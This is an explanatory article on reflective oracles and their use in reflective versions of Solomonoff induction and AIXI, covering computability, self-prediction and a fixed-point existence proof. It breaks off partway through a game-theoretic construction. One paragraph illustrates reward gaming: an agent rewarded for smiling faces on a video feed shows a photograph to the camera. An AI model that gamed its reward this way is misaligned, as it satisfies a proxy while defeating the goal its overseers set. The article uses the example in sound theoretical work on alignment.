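# Reflective Oracles and Reflective Versions of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI

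## The problem: predicting a world that contains the predictor

Solomonoff induction and AIXI are mathematical definitions of an ideal predictor and an ideal agent. Ray Solomonoff developed the predictor in the 1960s. It predicts how a sequence of symbols will continue by weighing every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far. In 2000, Marcus Hutter added actions and rewards to define AIXI. No computer can run either exactly, but theorists use them to describe what good prediction and good decisions would be if computing power were unlimited.

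Even with unlimited computing power, neither ideal has an accurate hypothesis for a world that contains the ideal itself or an equally powerful rival, because each is more powerful than any world it can consider. Real reasoners face such worlds all the time. A trader, for example, forecasts a market made up of other traders. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, proposed a repair in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (2015). It relies on a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about machines that consult that same device.

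### Solomonoff induction

The data arrive as a stream of bits. Before each bit, the predictor states a probability that it will be 1. Its hypotheses are programs for a fixed universal computer $U$, and a program fits the data if its output begins with the bits seen so far. Each program's starting weight halves with each extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, justifies favoring short programs on the grounds that the number of possible explanations doubles with each added bit, so any particular long explanation has to receive less weight.

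The probability of a finite string $x$ is the total weight of the programs that fit it:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,x \sqsubseteq U(p)} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here $p$ is a program, $|p|$ is its length in bits, $U(p)$ is what the computer $U$ prints when it runs $p$, and $x \sqsubseteq U(p)$ means that this output begins with $x$. Equivalently, $M(x)$ is the probability that $U$ prints something beginning with $x$ when its input is a series of fair coin flips. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$. The predictor learns by dropping programs from the sum when they get a bit wrong and dividing the probability among those that remain.

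Some programs print a string $x$ and then compute forever without printing another bit. Such a program counts towards $M(x)$ but not towards $M(x0)$ or $M(x1)$, so the probabilities of the two continuations can add up to less than the probability of $x$. This makes $M$ a semimeasure, which is a function $\nu$ that assigns at most 1 to the empty string and satisfies $\nu(x) \geq \nu(x0) + \nu(x1)$ for every string $x$. If both conditions hold with equality for all $x$, $\nu$ is a probability measure. Otherwise, the difference $\nu(x) - \nu(x0) - \nu(x1)$ is the probability that the stream stops at $x$. We can remove this shortfall by rescaling the conditional probabilities of the two continuations at every step so that they sum to 1, and the rescaled predictor forecasts just as well.

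There is a second way to write the same predictor, and the later theory mostly uses it. Take a class $\mathcal{M}$ of hypotheses, each of them a semimeasure that may itself involve chance, and average them:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu\, \nu(x), \qquad w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

$K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest description of $\nu$. No term of the sum is negative, so $\xi(x) \geq w_\nu\, \nu(x)$ for every $\nu$ in the sum. This property is called dominance, and nearly all the good properties of Solomonoff induction follow from it. Suppose a predictor's loss is $\log_2(1/q)$ bits whenever something happens to which it gave probability $q$. Taking logarithms of the inequality then shows that the total loss of $\xi$ never exceeds that of $\nu$ by more than $K(\nu)$ bits, however long the stream runs.

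When a computable process generates the data, Solomonoff induction's forecasts converge quickly to the true probabilities. If a predictor that knows the true process makes $E$ errors, Solomonoff induction makes an expected $E + O(\sqrt{E})$ errors, a bound cited in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). The expected number of extra errors therefore grows no faster than the square root of $E$.

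### Three levels of computability

Uncomputable quantities differ in how well programs can approximate them, and the argument about self-prediction depends on these differences. A real number is computable if some program, given any $n$, returns a fraction within $2^{-n}$ of it. It is lower semicomputable if some program prints fractions that never decrease and that approach it from below. Each fraction is a valid lower bound, but the program doesn't show how far it is from the number. A real number is limit computable if some program prints fractions that converge to it. These fractions may rise and fall along the way, and there need not be a computable bound on the error at any stage. The same definitions apply to functions, with a single program that must work for all inputs.

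The weight $M(x)$ is lower semicomputable, because one can approximate it from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-|p|}$ each time a program $p$ finishes printing $x$. A forecast is harder to compute because it is a ratio of two such weights, and a late increase in the estimate of the denominator can lower the estimated ratio. Leike and Hutter proved that these conditional probabilities are limit-computable but not lower semicomputable. They also considered excluding programs that eventually stop printing. For some universal computers, the result is no longer limit-computable, since the exclusion requires knowing which programs print forever.

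An ordinary computer can approximate a quantity only if it is limit-computable. The program that does so is an anytime algorithm: a user can stop it at any time and take its current answer, without knowing whether that answer is close. Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal that is not limit-computable could not guide practical work.

### AIXI

AIXI interacts with its environment in turns. On turn $t$ it emits an action $a_t$ and receives a percept, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the rule for the action on turn $k$ in one line:

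$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[r_k + \cdots + r_m\right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is Solomonoff's weighting with actions as an extra input. It adds up the weights of all programs $q$, of length $\ell(q)$, that would output exactly that series of percepts when given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The bracket holds the total reward from the current turn $k$ to the final turn $m$. In front of the bracket, sums over percepts alternate with maximums over actions. Each sum averages over what the environment might do, and each $\max$ picks the best action given everything that has happened by that turn. The result is a plan that gives an action for each series of percepts that might occur, and $\arg\max$ returns the plan's first action.

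The cut-off at turn $m$ is arbitrary, and a cut-off can lead to bad choices. Soares describes an agent that always looks exactly $h$ steps ahead and can press a button. Each time it presses the button, it loses 1 point immediately, gains 10 points $h$ steps later and loses 100 points on the step after that. The agent keeps pressing the button forever, because the penalty is always one step too far ahead for it to see. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) therefore also treats an infinite future, in which the reward on turn $t$ is multiplied by a weight $\gamma_t$ and the weights have a finite sum.

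They proved that AIXI in its standard form, with that infinite future, is not even limit-computable. One reason is that two actions can have equal value. Either will then do, but a converging approximation may never be enough to confirm that the values are exactly equal. The other reason is the usual definition of value, which conditions on the percepts never running out. With a different definition of value, an agent that only has to come within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best is limit-computable. Uncertainty about the environment makes the problem harder, since an agent that already knows which computable probability measure it faces can compute an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy outright.

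### Why the forecasts fall outside the class

No computable predictor dominates every computable hypothesis. To see why, let $P$ be any computable predictor, and define a stream $z$ whose next bit is 0 whenever $P$ gives 1 a probability above one half, and 1 otherwise. Then $P$ gives each actual bit probability at most one half, so it gives the first $t$ bits together probability at most $2^{-t}$. But a program can generate $z$ by running $P$ and doing the opposite, so one of the computable hypotheses gives the bits of $z$ probability 1. For $P$ to dominate that hypothesis, there would have to be a fixed weight $w > 0$ such that $P$ gives the first $t$ bits probability at least $w$ for every $t$. This is impossible because $2^{-t}$ eventually falls below any such $w$. This kind of argument, which feeds a procedure to something built to contradict it, is called diagonalization.

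Solomonoff gets around this by enlarging the class. Kusum (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that no program can list exactly the computable measures. But a program can list all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, and $M$ is a member of that list that dominates the rest. So in one sense Solomonoff's predictor does belong to its own class, and Solomonoff induction can learn a world that produces its bits by feeding coin flips to $U$.

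The drawback of the enlargement, according to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), is that the predictions derived from the universal semimeasure are not semicomputable, although the semimeasure itself is. In a world that contains a Solomonoff predictor, something can read those predictions and react to them. Now let the contrary stream $z$ use the forecasts of $M$. As before, $M$ gives the first $t$ bits probability at most $2^{-t}$, so $z$ cannot be among the hypotheses that $M$ dominates. In *Forum Digest*, a summary of the early work on reflective oracles, jessicata (2015) draws the general conclusion that an environment containing the inductor is uncomputable, so the guarantee of accuracy no longer applies.

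This is less bad for prediction than it sounds. The fair coin is one of the hypotheses too, so dominance also gives a lower bound: $M$ assigns the first $t$ bits at least some constant times $2^{-t}$. Together the two bounds force the forecasts on this stream towards one half, even though anyone with a copy of those forecasts could predict the stream perfectly. More generally, Demski and Garrabrant point out that the predictor's excess loss over any computable predictor is bounded whatever the world is like. But they also note that when the truth lies outside the class, beliefs can oscillate forever, probabilities may be badly calibrated, and estimates of hidden quantities can be wrong. The problem is more serious for an agent than for a forecaster, because existing optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume that the true environment is in the class.

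Giving the predictor enough power to compute its forecasts exactly does not enable it to predict a world that contains it, as Fallenstein and colleagues explain. To forecast, the predictor must find the next bit under each hypothesis, but some hypotheses are programs that loop forever, and a predictor that simply ran them would get stuck too. It therefore needs a halting oracle, an imaginary black box that correctly determines whether a given program will ever stop, so that it can skip the programs that loop. But the predictor is then itself a machine with a halting oracle, and the oracle works only for machines without one.

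A halting oracle cannot be extended to cover machines that use it, as Benja Fallenstein's post *Multibit reflective oracles* explains. If the oracle could tell whether such machines loop, one could write a machine that queries the oracle about itself and loops exactly when the answer is that it won't, so either answer would be wrong. A stronger oracle can handle machines that use the ordinary halting oracle, but not machines that use the stronger oracle itself, and the same limit applies to every oracle above it.

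Kusum states the same obstacle for prediction relative to any deterministic oracle $A$. If every hypothesis can consult $A$, a dominating predictor for the resulting class of semimeasures makes forecasts that are limit-computable with $A$ but not computable with it. The halting oracle for machines that use $A$, written $A'$, makes those forecasts computable. But if the world may also contain $A'$, the hypotheses must be allowed to consult it too. The same problem then recurs one level up, because $A'$ cannot compute the forecasts of the dominating predictor for this larger class.

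Replacing the halting oracle with one that may give either bit for a looping program also fails, even though the predictor needs only some bit to continue. Let $O$ be such an oracle, which must still give the correct bit for any program that returns 0 or 1. Let $D$ be the machine that queries $O$ about $D$'s own output and then returns the opposite of the answer. Since $O$ always answers, $D$ always halts, so $O$ must answer correctly about it. But $D$ returns 1 if the answer is 0, and 0 if the answer is 1, so either answer is wrong. The remaining option is to drop the assumption that the oracle's answer is a fixed bit. A reflective oracle does this by answering some questions at random.

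### Naturalized induction

The missing self-model is one symptom of a larger problem. Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction* defines the task as building a reasoner that treats itself, its data and its conclusions as reducible to the physical things it believes in. A "Cartesian" reasoner instead assumes a strict boundary between itself and its environment, and Solomonoff induction is Bensinger's standard example. His subproblems go well beyond computability. They include finding the limits of AIXI-like designs, choosing a formal language for hypotheses, and deciding how exotic a physics those hypotheses may describe. They also include setting priors over "bridge hypotheses", which link the reasoner's internal states to physical objects, and conditioning properly on the reasoner's existence.

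Soares approaches the matter by asking what a precise statement of the problem would look like. Solomonoff's version has one. An environment is a Turing machine $T$ that prints bits, and the score $S_T(A)$ of a predictor $A$ on that environment is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the bits that appeared. Its overall score is

$$SI(A) = \sum_{T} 2^{-\langle T \rangle}\, S_T(A)$$

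where $\langle T \rangle$ is the number of bits needed to specify $T$. Solomonoff induction is the idealised solution. For a predictor that its own environment computes, each ingredient of the formula comes into doubt. Most Turing machines do not contain the predictor at all, and nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for one to contain it. The right set of environments must also include reality, whose physics may yet surprise everyone. Scoring is unclear when the predictor can build itself new sensors, or can make the world easier to predict by changing it. And a preference for simplicity needs a definition of simplicity for "possible realities", whatever those turn out to be.

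Solomonoff induction requires the predictor to be larger than its environment, so a scaled-down version still fails when the predictor is part of the environment. Soares imagines an inductor that considers only programs shorter than $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per turn. Considering them all takes more than $t$ steps, so any world containing this inductor also takes more than $t$ steps per turn. The inductor therefore assigns zero probability to its own existence.

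Actions raise a further problem, which Soares illustrates with the Heating Up game. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or crack the box and take all ten, but cracking the box requires an enormous computation, and a thermometer in the box destroys every prize if the agent gets too hot. Hutter's environments can't represent this game because they receive only the agent's action, while the outcome here depends on how much heat the agent gave off while computing its action. To score an agent at this game, we would have to locate it inside the world and specify what it could have done there, and neither step has an accepted definition.

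Soares adds that rewards are a poor substitute for goals. An agent rewarded for smiling faces on a video feed can earn its reward by putting a photograph in front of the camera. If the goal is about the world instead, the agent has to find the objects its goal refers to in its own model of the world. His example is an agent that should make diamond, defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the agent's best model of physics is a quantum-mechanical program, something must still identify which parts of the computation represent carbon atoms. He calls this problem ontology identification.

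Naturalized induction involves several separate difficulties. One is that the hypotheses must include worlds containing reasoners as powerful as the one doing the reasoning. Another is self-prediction. A forecast can change what it forecasts, so even a reasoner with all the power it needs might have no answer that stays true once given. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road that is still under construction, when the builders will read the map and build the road to prove it wrong.

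The reasoner also has to locate itself by working out which part of the world does its thinking and receives its data. It has to allow for the world changing it other than through its senses, for example through heat, damage or an upgrade. Finally, a reasoner smaller than its world has too little computation to work out everything its hypotheses imply, so it must assign probabilities to logical claims as well as empirical ones. These difficulties interact, but solving one may not solve the others. For example, an agent can share its world with equally powerful agents while still having unlimited time to think and being affected by the world only through its senses.

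Fallenstein and colleagues developed reflective oracles because the environments in classical Solomonoff induction and AIXI cannot contain other equally powerful systems. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes their solution as replacing an endless hierarchy of oracles with a single oracle that covers the machines that use it. They had to deal with a form of self-prediction, because machines like $D$ arise once a single oracle replaces the hierarchy, but they did not try to solve the rest of the problem. jessicata wrote in 2015 that reflective oracles "aren't a complete solution" to naturalized induction, and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still named unbounded computation as the main serious limitation of the reflective version of AIXI.

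## What a reflective oracle is and how it answers questions about itself

A reflective oracle answers questions about how likely a machine is to output 1, and it may answer some of them at random. These probabilistic oracle machines are Turing machines that can flip coins and query the oracle. Because the coin flips and the oracle's answers can differ between runs, the same machine may output 1 on one run and 0 on another.

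Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that predicting a machine by running it fails when the predictions go in a circle. If machine A runs machine B to find out what B does, and B runs A, neither ever finishes. A query to the oracle takes a single step whatever machine it is about, so A and B can each query the oracle about the other and still halt.

### The query and the conditions on the reply

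A query to an oracle $O$ consists of a machine $T$, an input string $x$ and a rational threshold $p$ between 0 and 1. It is roughly the question of whether $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$ when it runs on $x$ with access to the same oracle. The oracle replies 1 for yes and 0 for no. We write $T^O(x)$ for the machine's output and $O(T,x,p)$ for the probability that the oracle replies 1.

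Suppose that $T$ always halts and outputs a bit. A reflective oracle then has to satisfy

$$P(T^O(x)=1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1$$

$$P(T^O(x)=1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0$$

If $T$ outputs 1 with probability exactly $p$, the oracle may reply 0 or 1, or choose between them at random with any odds. For example, if a machine outputs the result of a fair coin flip, the oracle always replies 1 at threshold 0.49 and always replies 0 at threshold 0.51, but it may give either reply at 0.5.

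These conditions check a complete table of reply probabilities for consistency, and the oracle is reflective if its table passes for every query. They don't give a way to compute the replies, because the machine $T$ may itself query $O$, so its output probabilities can depend on the replies that the conditions constrain. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that a table that passes for every query exists.

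Each call to the oracle uses fresh randomness, as Kusum specifies. If a machine makes the same query twice and the oracle answers at random, the two answers are independent, like two flips of the same biased coin. The table of probabilities therefore fully describes the oracle.

The 2015 game theory paper left out the input $x$, but prediction requires it. A hypothesis about a stream of bits has to produce endless output. One of Fallenstein's earlier versions of the oracle handled this with queries about whether a machine's whole output begins with a given string. (In that version, a reply of 1 meant the threshold was above the probability, the reverse of the convention here.) Fallenstein's post *single bit reflective oracles are enough* describes a simpler method, in which the machine takes all the bits so far as input and outputs only the next one. The oracle then gives the probability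 of each bit given the earlier ones, and multiplying these gives the probability of any string.

### Machines that query the oracle about themselves

To query the oracle about itself, a machine needs its own source code, which it can get by quining. The program stores a text containing all of its code except the stored text itself. When it runs, it rebuilds the full source by combining that text with a quoted copy of it. Stephen Kleene proved that any program can be rewritten to have access to its own source in this way. Two programs can also have each other's source code.

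The liar machine $L$ queries the oracle about itself at threshold 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the reply:

$$L^O() = 1 - O(L, \epsilon, 1/2)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the empty input, and $O$ in the formula stands for the oracle's reply. Let $a$ be the probability that the reply is 1, so that $L$ outputs 1 with probability $1-a$. If $1-a$ were greater than 1/2, the oracle would have to reply 1 every time, but then $L$ would never output 1. If $1-a$ were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to reply 0 every time, but then $L$ would always output 1. So $1-a$ must equal 1/2, and every reflective oracle replies 1 to this query with probability 1/2.

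As with the machine $D$ in the previous section, an oracle with fixed replies can't answer consistently about $L$. A reflective oracle avoids this problem because it reports the probability of an output, not the output of a particular run. Another machine can use the oracle to determine that $L$ behaves like a fair coin, but not to predict what $L$ will output on a given run.

The odds need not be even. Take a machine that queries the oracle about itself at threshold 1/2, then outputs 1 with probability 0.2 if the reply is 1 and with probability 0.9 if the reply is 0. Overall it outputs 1 with probability

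$$0.2a + 0.9(1-a) = 0.9 - 0.7a$$

If the oracle always replied 1, the machine would output 1 with probability 0.2, which is below the threshold of 1/2, so the oracle would have to reply 0. But if it always replied 0, that probability would be 0.9, and it would have to reply 1. The oracle is therefore consistent only if it replies 1 with probability $a = 4/7$, which makes the machine's probability exactly 1/2. If the machine used a threshold of 0.3 instead, $a$ would be $6/7$ and the machine would output 1 with probability 0.3, again matching the threshold.

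Sometimes several replies are consistent. Suppose a machine outputs whatever the oracle replies about it at threshold 1/2, and let $a$ be the probability that it outputs 1. Then $a=0$, $a=1/2$ and $a=1$ all satisfy the conditions. There are therefore many reflective oracles, and the choice between them affects what some machines do. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the machines in some set query the oracle only about one another, any consistent replies about that set can be extended to a full reflective oracle.

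### Completion: machines that may never halt

A predictor that considers all programs also needs useful answers about machines that sometimes loop. According to jessicata, an early version of the oracle returned 0 for any machine that could fail to halt under some oracle. This made Solomonoff induction awkward to define, because the construction had to guard against such machines at every step. In January 2015, *Multibit reflective oracles* replaced that rule by having the oracle treat a looping machine as if it kept producing bits from some arbitrary distribution.

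For single bits, the conditions become

$$P(T^O(x)=1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1$$

$$P(T^O(x)=0) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0$$

If $T$ always halts, it outputs 0 with probability greater than $1-p$ exactly when it outputs 1 with probability less than $p$, so nothing changes. But suppose $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise loops. The oracle must then return 1 at every threshold $p$ below 0.3 and 0 at every threshold above 0.5.

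Between 0.3 and 0.5, these two conditions leave the reply open. Kusum, like Wyeth and colleagues, adds a requirement that for each machine and input there is one cutoff $q$, with

$$P(T^O(x)=1) \;\leq\; q \;\leq\; 1 - P(T^O(x)=0)$$

The oracle always answers 1 at thresholds below $q$ and 0 at thresholds above it, and may randomise only at $p = q$. In the example, $q$ is from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle in effect divides the missing 0.2 between the two bits, and treats $T$ as a machine that outputs 1 with probability $q$ and 0 with probability $1-q$. This distribution is the completion of $T$. Completing the distribution at every history turns a semimeasure, which may lose probability as the string grows, into a probability measure that gives every string at least as much probability as the semimeasure did.

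Rescaling 0.3 and 0.5 to sum to 1 would give $q = 0.375$. A reflective oracle may use that value but doesn't have to. Wyeth and colleagues note that it can even choose different values for two machines with identical output probabilities, because the cutoff depends on the machine's code. A machine that never outputs anything can have any $q$ from 0 to 1. So every probability measure is computable with some reflective oracle, but no single oracle works for all of them, because there are only countably many machines and uncountably many measures.

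This freedom also explains why a reflective oracle is not in general a halting oracle. Consider a machine that runs an ordinary program and outputs 1 if the program finishes. If the program finishes, $q = 1$. If it loops, $q$ can be anything, including 1, so a reply of 1 doesn't prove that the program halts. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, proved that no single machine can decide halting correctly with every reflective oracle. Some oracles can be used to tell which ordinary programs halt, because they set $q = 0$ for all the ones that loop. This isn't a contradiction, because ordinary programs don't query the oracle.

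### Finding and sampling the completed probability

A machine can find $q$ by binary search. It queries the oracle at threshold 1/2, moves to 3/4 if the reply is 1 or to 1/4 if the reply is 0, and continues halving the interval that contains $q$. In this way, $n$ queries determine $q$ to within $2^{-n}$. The search works even if $T$ loops, because it never runs $T$.

Suppose that the oracle gives all of the missing probability in the example to 0, so that $q = 0.3$. The search then begins as follows:

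| Round | Threshold | Reply | Interval containing $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 4 | 5/16 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 5 | 9/32 | 1 | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |
| 6 | 19/64 | 1 | 0.296875 to 0.3125 |

The replies 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 are the first binary digits of 0.3, which is 0.010011001… in binary.

Often a machine needs a random bit that is 1 with probability $q$, and for this it doesn't need to know $q$. In their 2015 talk on reflective Solomonoff induction, Fallenstein and colleagues gave a method that adds a fair coin flip to each round of the search. On heads, the machine outputs the oracle's reply at the current threshold and halts. On tails, it uses the reply to pick the next threshold and flips again. It halts in round $n$ with probability $2^{-n}$ and then outputs the $n$th binary digit of $q$. For $q = 0.3$,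 the rounds with digit 1 are 2, 5, 6, 9, 10 and so on, so the probability of outputting 1 is

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{32} + \frac{1}{64} + \frac{1}{512} + \frac{1}{1024} + \cdots = 0.3$$

The chance that the machine is still running after $n$ rounds is $2^{-n}$, so it halts with probability 1 and takes two rounds on average. The same method turns any machine $T$ into one that halts with probability 1 and is at least as likely as $T$ to output each bit.

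Both procedures still work if the search hits $q$ exactly. For example, if $q = 1/2$, the first reply may be random. A first reply of 1 is followed by all 0s, which gives 0.1000…, and a first reply of 0 is followed by all 1s, which gives 0.0111…. Both equal 1/2 in binary.

With a reflective oracle, sampling from a proper distribution is therefore equivalent to computing its probabilities to any precision. If a machine samples from the distribution and always halts, the binary search can find the probabilities. A machine that has the probabilities can sample by comparing them with a random number that it generates bit by bit. Wyeth and colleagues call strategies that can be sampled or computed in this way reflective-oracle computable (rO-computable), and the term fits other distributions equally well.

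### Why no machine can test for equality

A machine can approximate $q$ to any precision, but it cannot reliably test whether $q$ equals a given number. Suppose a procedure could always determine whether $q = 1/2$. We could then build a machine that applies the procedure to itself and outputs 1 if $q = 1/2$. Otherwise, it runs the binary search on itself until the remaining interval excludes 1/2, then outputs 1 if $q$ is below 1/2 and 0 if it is above. This machine always halts, so $q$ must equal its actual probability of outputting 1. But that probability is 1 when $q$ is at most 1/2 and 0 when $q$ is greater, so no value of $q$ satisfies this requirement.

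The paradox disappears if the machine skips the equality test and just runs the search until the interval excludes 1/2, then outputs the less likely bit. If $q$ were anything other than 1/2, the search would end and the output would contradict $q$. So $q$ is 1/2, the search goes on forever, and the machine never outputs anything. This is consistent because the oracle can assign any probability, including 1/2, to the output of a machine that never halts.

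If a machine makes the same query twice and gets different replies, it knows that the threshold equals $q$. But the oracle may also give a constant reply at equality, so identical replies don't show that the threshold differs from $q$. A machine can't use differing replies to refute the oracle either. For example, suppose a machine queries the oracle about itself ten times at threshold 1/2, then outputs 0 if all ten replies are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. If the oracle replies 1 with probability $a$, the machine outputs 1 with probability $1 - a^{10}$. The oracle is consistent only if $a = 2^{-1/10}$, or about 0.933. All ten replies are then 1 with probability 1/2, so $q$ is still 1/2.

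### Strict and loose definitions, and larger alphabets

Wyeth and colleagues call an oracle with a single cutoff $q$ for each machine and input a step reflective oracle, because its probability of replying 1 steps down from 1 to 0 as the threshold passes $q$. Leike and colleagues used a looser definition, which differs only for machines that sometimes fail to halt. For those machines, it requires only the two conditions. In the example with probabilities 0.3 and 0.5, their oracle could reply 1 with probability 0.2 at threshold 0.35 and with probability 0.9 at threshold 0.45.

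Under the looser definition, repeated binary searches can end at different points, so Leike and colleagues use the average end point as the completed probability. Suppose a machine never outputs anything and the oracle returns 1 for it with probability 0.7 at every threshold strictly between 0 and 1. Each binary digit the search finds is then 1 with probability 0.7, so the average end point is also 0.7. The looser definition slightly simplifies the proof that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, but it covers only machines that output bits and is hard to extend to larger alphabets.

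The strict definition extends more easily to larger alphabets. The query also names a symbol $\alpha$ and asks whether $T$ outputs $\alpha$ with probability above $p$. Each symbol has its own cutoff $q_\alpha$, which must be at least the probability that $T$ outputs $\alpha$, and the cutoffs must sum to 1. If a machine outputs three symbols with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 and otherwise loops, the cutoffs could be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

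Modeling agents requires one more refinement, because some machines choose actions and others produce percepts. Wyeth and colleagues give each symbol a type and require the cutoffs to sum to 1 within each type. When a query is about an action, the oracle treats any percept the machine outputs like a failure to halt and divides the percept's probability among the actions. Two separate oracles, one for actions and one for percepts, would not work, because each would have to answer questions about machines that use the other.

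## Why reflective oracles exist and how one can be approximated

The conditions on a reflective oracle constrain infinitely many replies, many of which depend on one another. In their 2015 game theory paper, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some table of replies satisfies all the conditions. They define a rule for revising a table, then use a fixed-point theorem to show that some table is among its own permitted revisions.

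### The fixed-point proof

The proof describes an oracle by two functions. The function $\text{query}(s,p)$ is the probability that the oracle replies 1 to a query about $s$ at threshold $p$, and $\text{eval}(s)$ is the probability it assigns to $s$ outputting 1. The configuration $s$ consists of a machine's code and the current contents of its tapes, including the input. Each step of computation turns one configuration into the next, so the rule can relate the two without running the machine to the end.

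Take any pair (query, eval), however inconsistent. The rule specifies which pairs (query′, eval′) are permitted revisions of it. The new replies must fit the old output probabilities:

$$\text{eval}(s) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{query}'(s,p) = 1$$

$$\text{eval}(s) < p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{query}'(s,p) = 0$$

If $\text{eval}(s) = p$, then $\text{query}'(s,p)$ may be any number from 0 to 1. The new output probabilities depend on what the machine does in its next step:

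| Next step from $s$ | Permitted value of $\text{eval}'(s)$ |
|---|---|
| Moves to configuration $u$ | $\text{eval}(u)$ |
| Flips a coin, moving to $u$ with probability $r$ and otherwise to $v$ | $r\,\text{eval}(u) + (1-r)\,\text{eval}(v)$ |
| Makes the query $(w,p)$, moving to $u$ if the reply is 1 and to $v$ if it is 0 | $a\,\text{eval}(u) + (1-a)\,\text{eval}(v)$, where $a = \text{query}(w,p)$ |
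| Halts with output 1 | 1 |
| Halts with output 0 | 0 |
| Halts with any other output | Any number from 0 to 1 |

A pair is a fixed point if it is a permitted revision of itself. Its replies then agree with its output probabilities, which in turn agree with what each machine does next.

The liar machine $L$ queries the oracle about $L$ itself at threshold 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the reply. It shows why the rule leaves the reply open when the probability of outputting 1 equals the threshold. Let $a$ be the probability that the reply is 1, so that $L$ outputs 1 with probability $1-a$. Ignoring the few revisions it takes for values to pass through $L$'s steps, the rule changes $a$ to 1 if $a$ is below 1/2 and to 0 if $a$ is above 1/2. If the rule also required a reply of 0 or 1 at $a = 1/2$, it would change every value of $a$. Because the rule permits any value there, $a$ can stay at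 1/2.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this reasoning to any finite number of dimensions. It applies to a rule that assigns to each point of a compact, convex set a non-empty, convex, closed set of permitted revisions. If the rule has a closed graph, some point is a permitted revision of itself. A closed graph means that if a sequence of points converges and a sequence of their permitted revisions converges too, the limit of the revisions is a permitted revision of the limit point. An oracle has infinitely many dimensions, because it has a separate number for every configuration and every query, so the proof uses Ky Fan's infinite-dimensional version of the theorem from 1952.

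The space of all pairs meets the requirements because each number in a pair can be anything from 0 to 1. The space is therefore a product of closed intervals, which is compact, and the average of any two pairs is also a pair.

The sets of permitted revisions also meet these requirements. Each condition concerns one number in the new pair and depends only on the old pair, so no two conditions conflict. Each new number can therefore take either exactly one value or any value from 0 to 1, which makes the set of permitted revisions non-empty, convex and closed.

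To show that the graph is closed, suppose a sequence of pairs converges to a pair with $\text{eval}(s) > p$. From some point on, the pairs in the sequence also have $\text{eval}(s) > p$, so their revised replies are all 1, and the limit of those replies is 1. The case $\text{eval}(s) < p$ works the same way, and at equality every reply is permitted. The conditions on eval′ are equations between continuous quantities, so they also hold in the limit. The graph would not be closed if the rule required the reply 0 at equality. For example, if $\text{eval}(s)$ took the values $p + 1/n$ for $n = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, the revised replies would all be 1, but the rule would require 0 at the limit.

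Kakutani's theorem therefore gives a fixed point, whose query function defines the oracle. It remains to show that eval matches what the machines actually do with this oracle. For any number of steps $t$,

$$P(s \text{ outputs 1 within } t \text{ steps}) \;\leq\; \text{eval}(s) \;\leq\; 1 - P(s \text{ outputs 0 within } t \text{ steps})$$

For $t = 0$, this means only that $\text{eval}(s)$ is between 0 and 1. If it holds for $t$ steps, it holds for $t+1$, because $\text{eval}(s)$ is the average of eval over the possible next configurations, weighted by their probabilities. Letting $t$ grow shows that $\text{eval}(s)$ is at least the probability that the machine ever outputs 1 and at most 1 minus the probability that it ever outputs 0. These are the conditions on the cutoff $q$ from the previous section, so the oracle is reflective even for machines that may loop.

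Wyeth and colleagues extend the proof to larger alphabets by letting $\text{eval}(s)$ be a probability distribution over symbols. An average of distributions is again a distribution, so the rest of the argument hardly changes.

### Finding replies by solving a game

Kakutani's theorem doesn't show how to find the fixed point. For certain finite sets of queries, Fallenstein and colleagues give a more elementary construction based on game theory. In their game, each player chooses 0 or 1, possibly at random. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved that every finite game has one.

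The construction starts with $n$ queries, where query $i$ concerns machine $T_i$ and threshold $p_i$. The set of queries must be closed, meaning that the machines $T_i$ make only queries from the set. It must also be bounded, so no machine makes more than some number $B$ of queries in a run. Each query gets one main player, $B$ copy players and $B$ auxiliary players, so the game has $n(2B+1)$ players.

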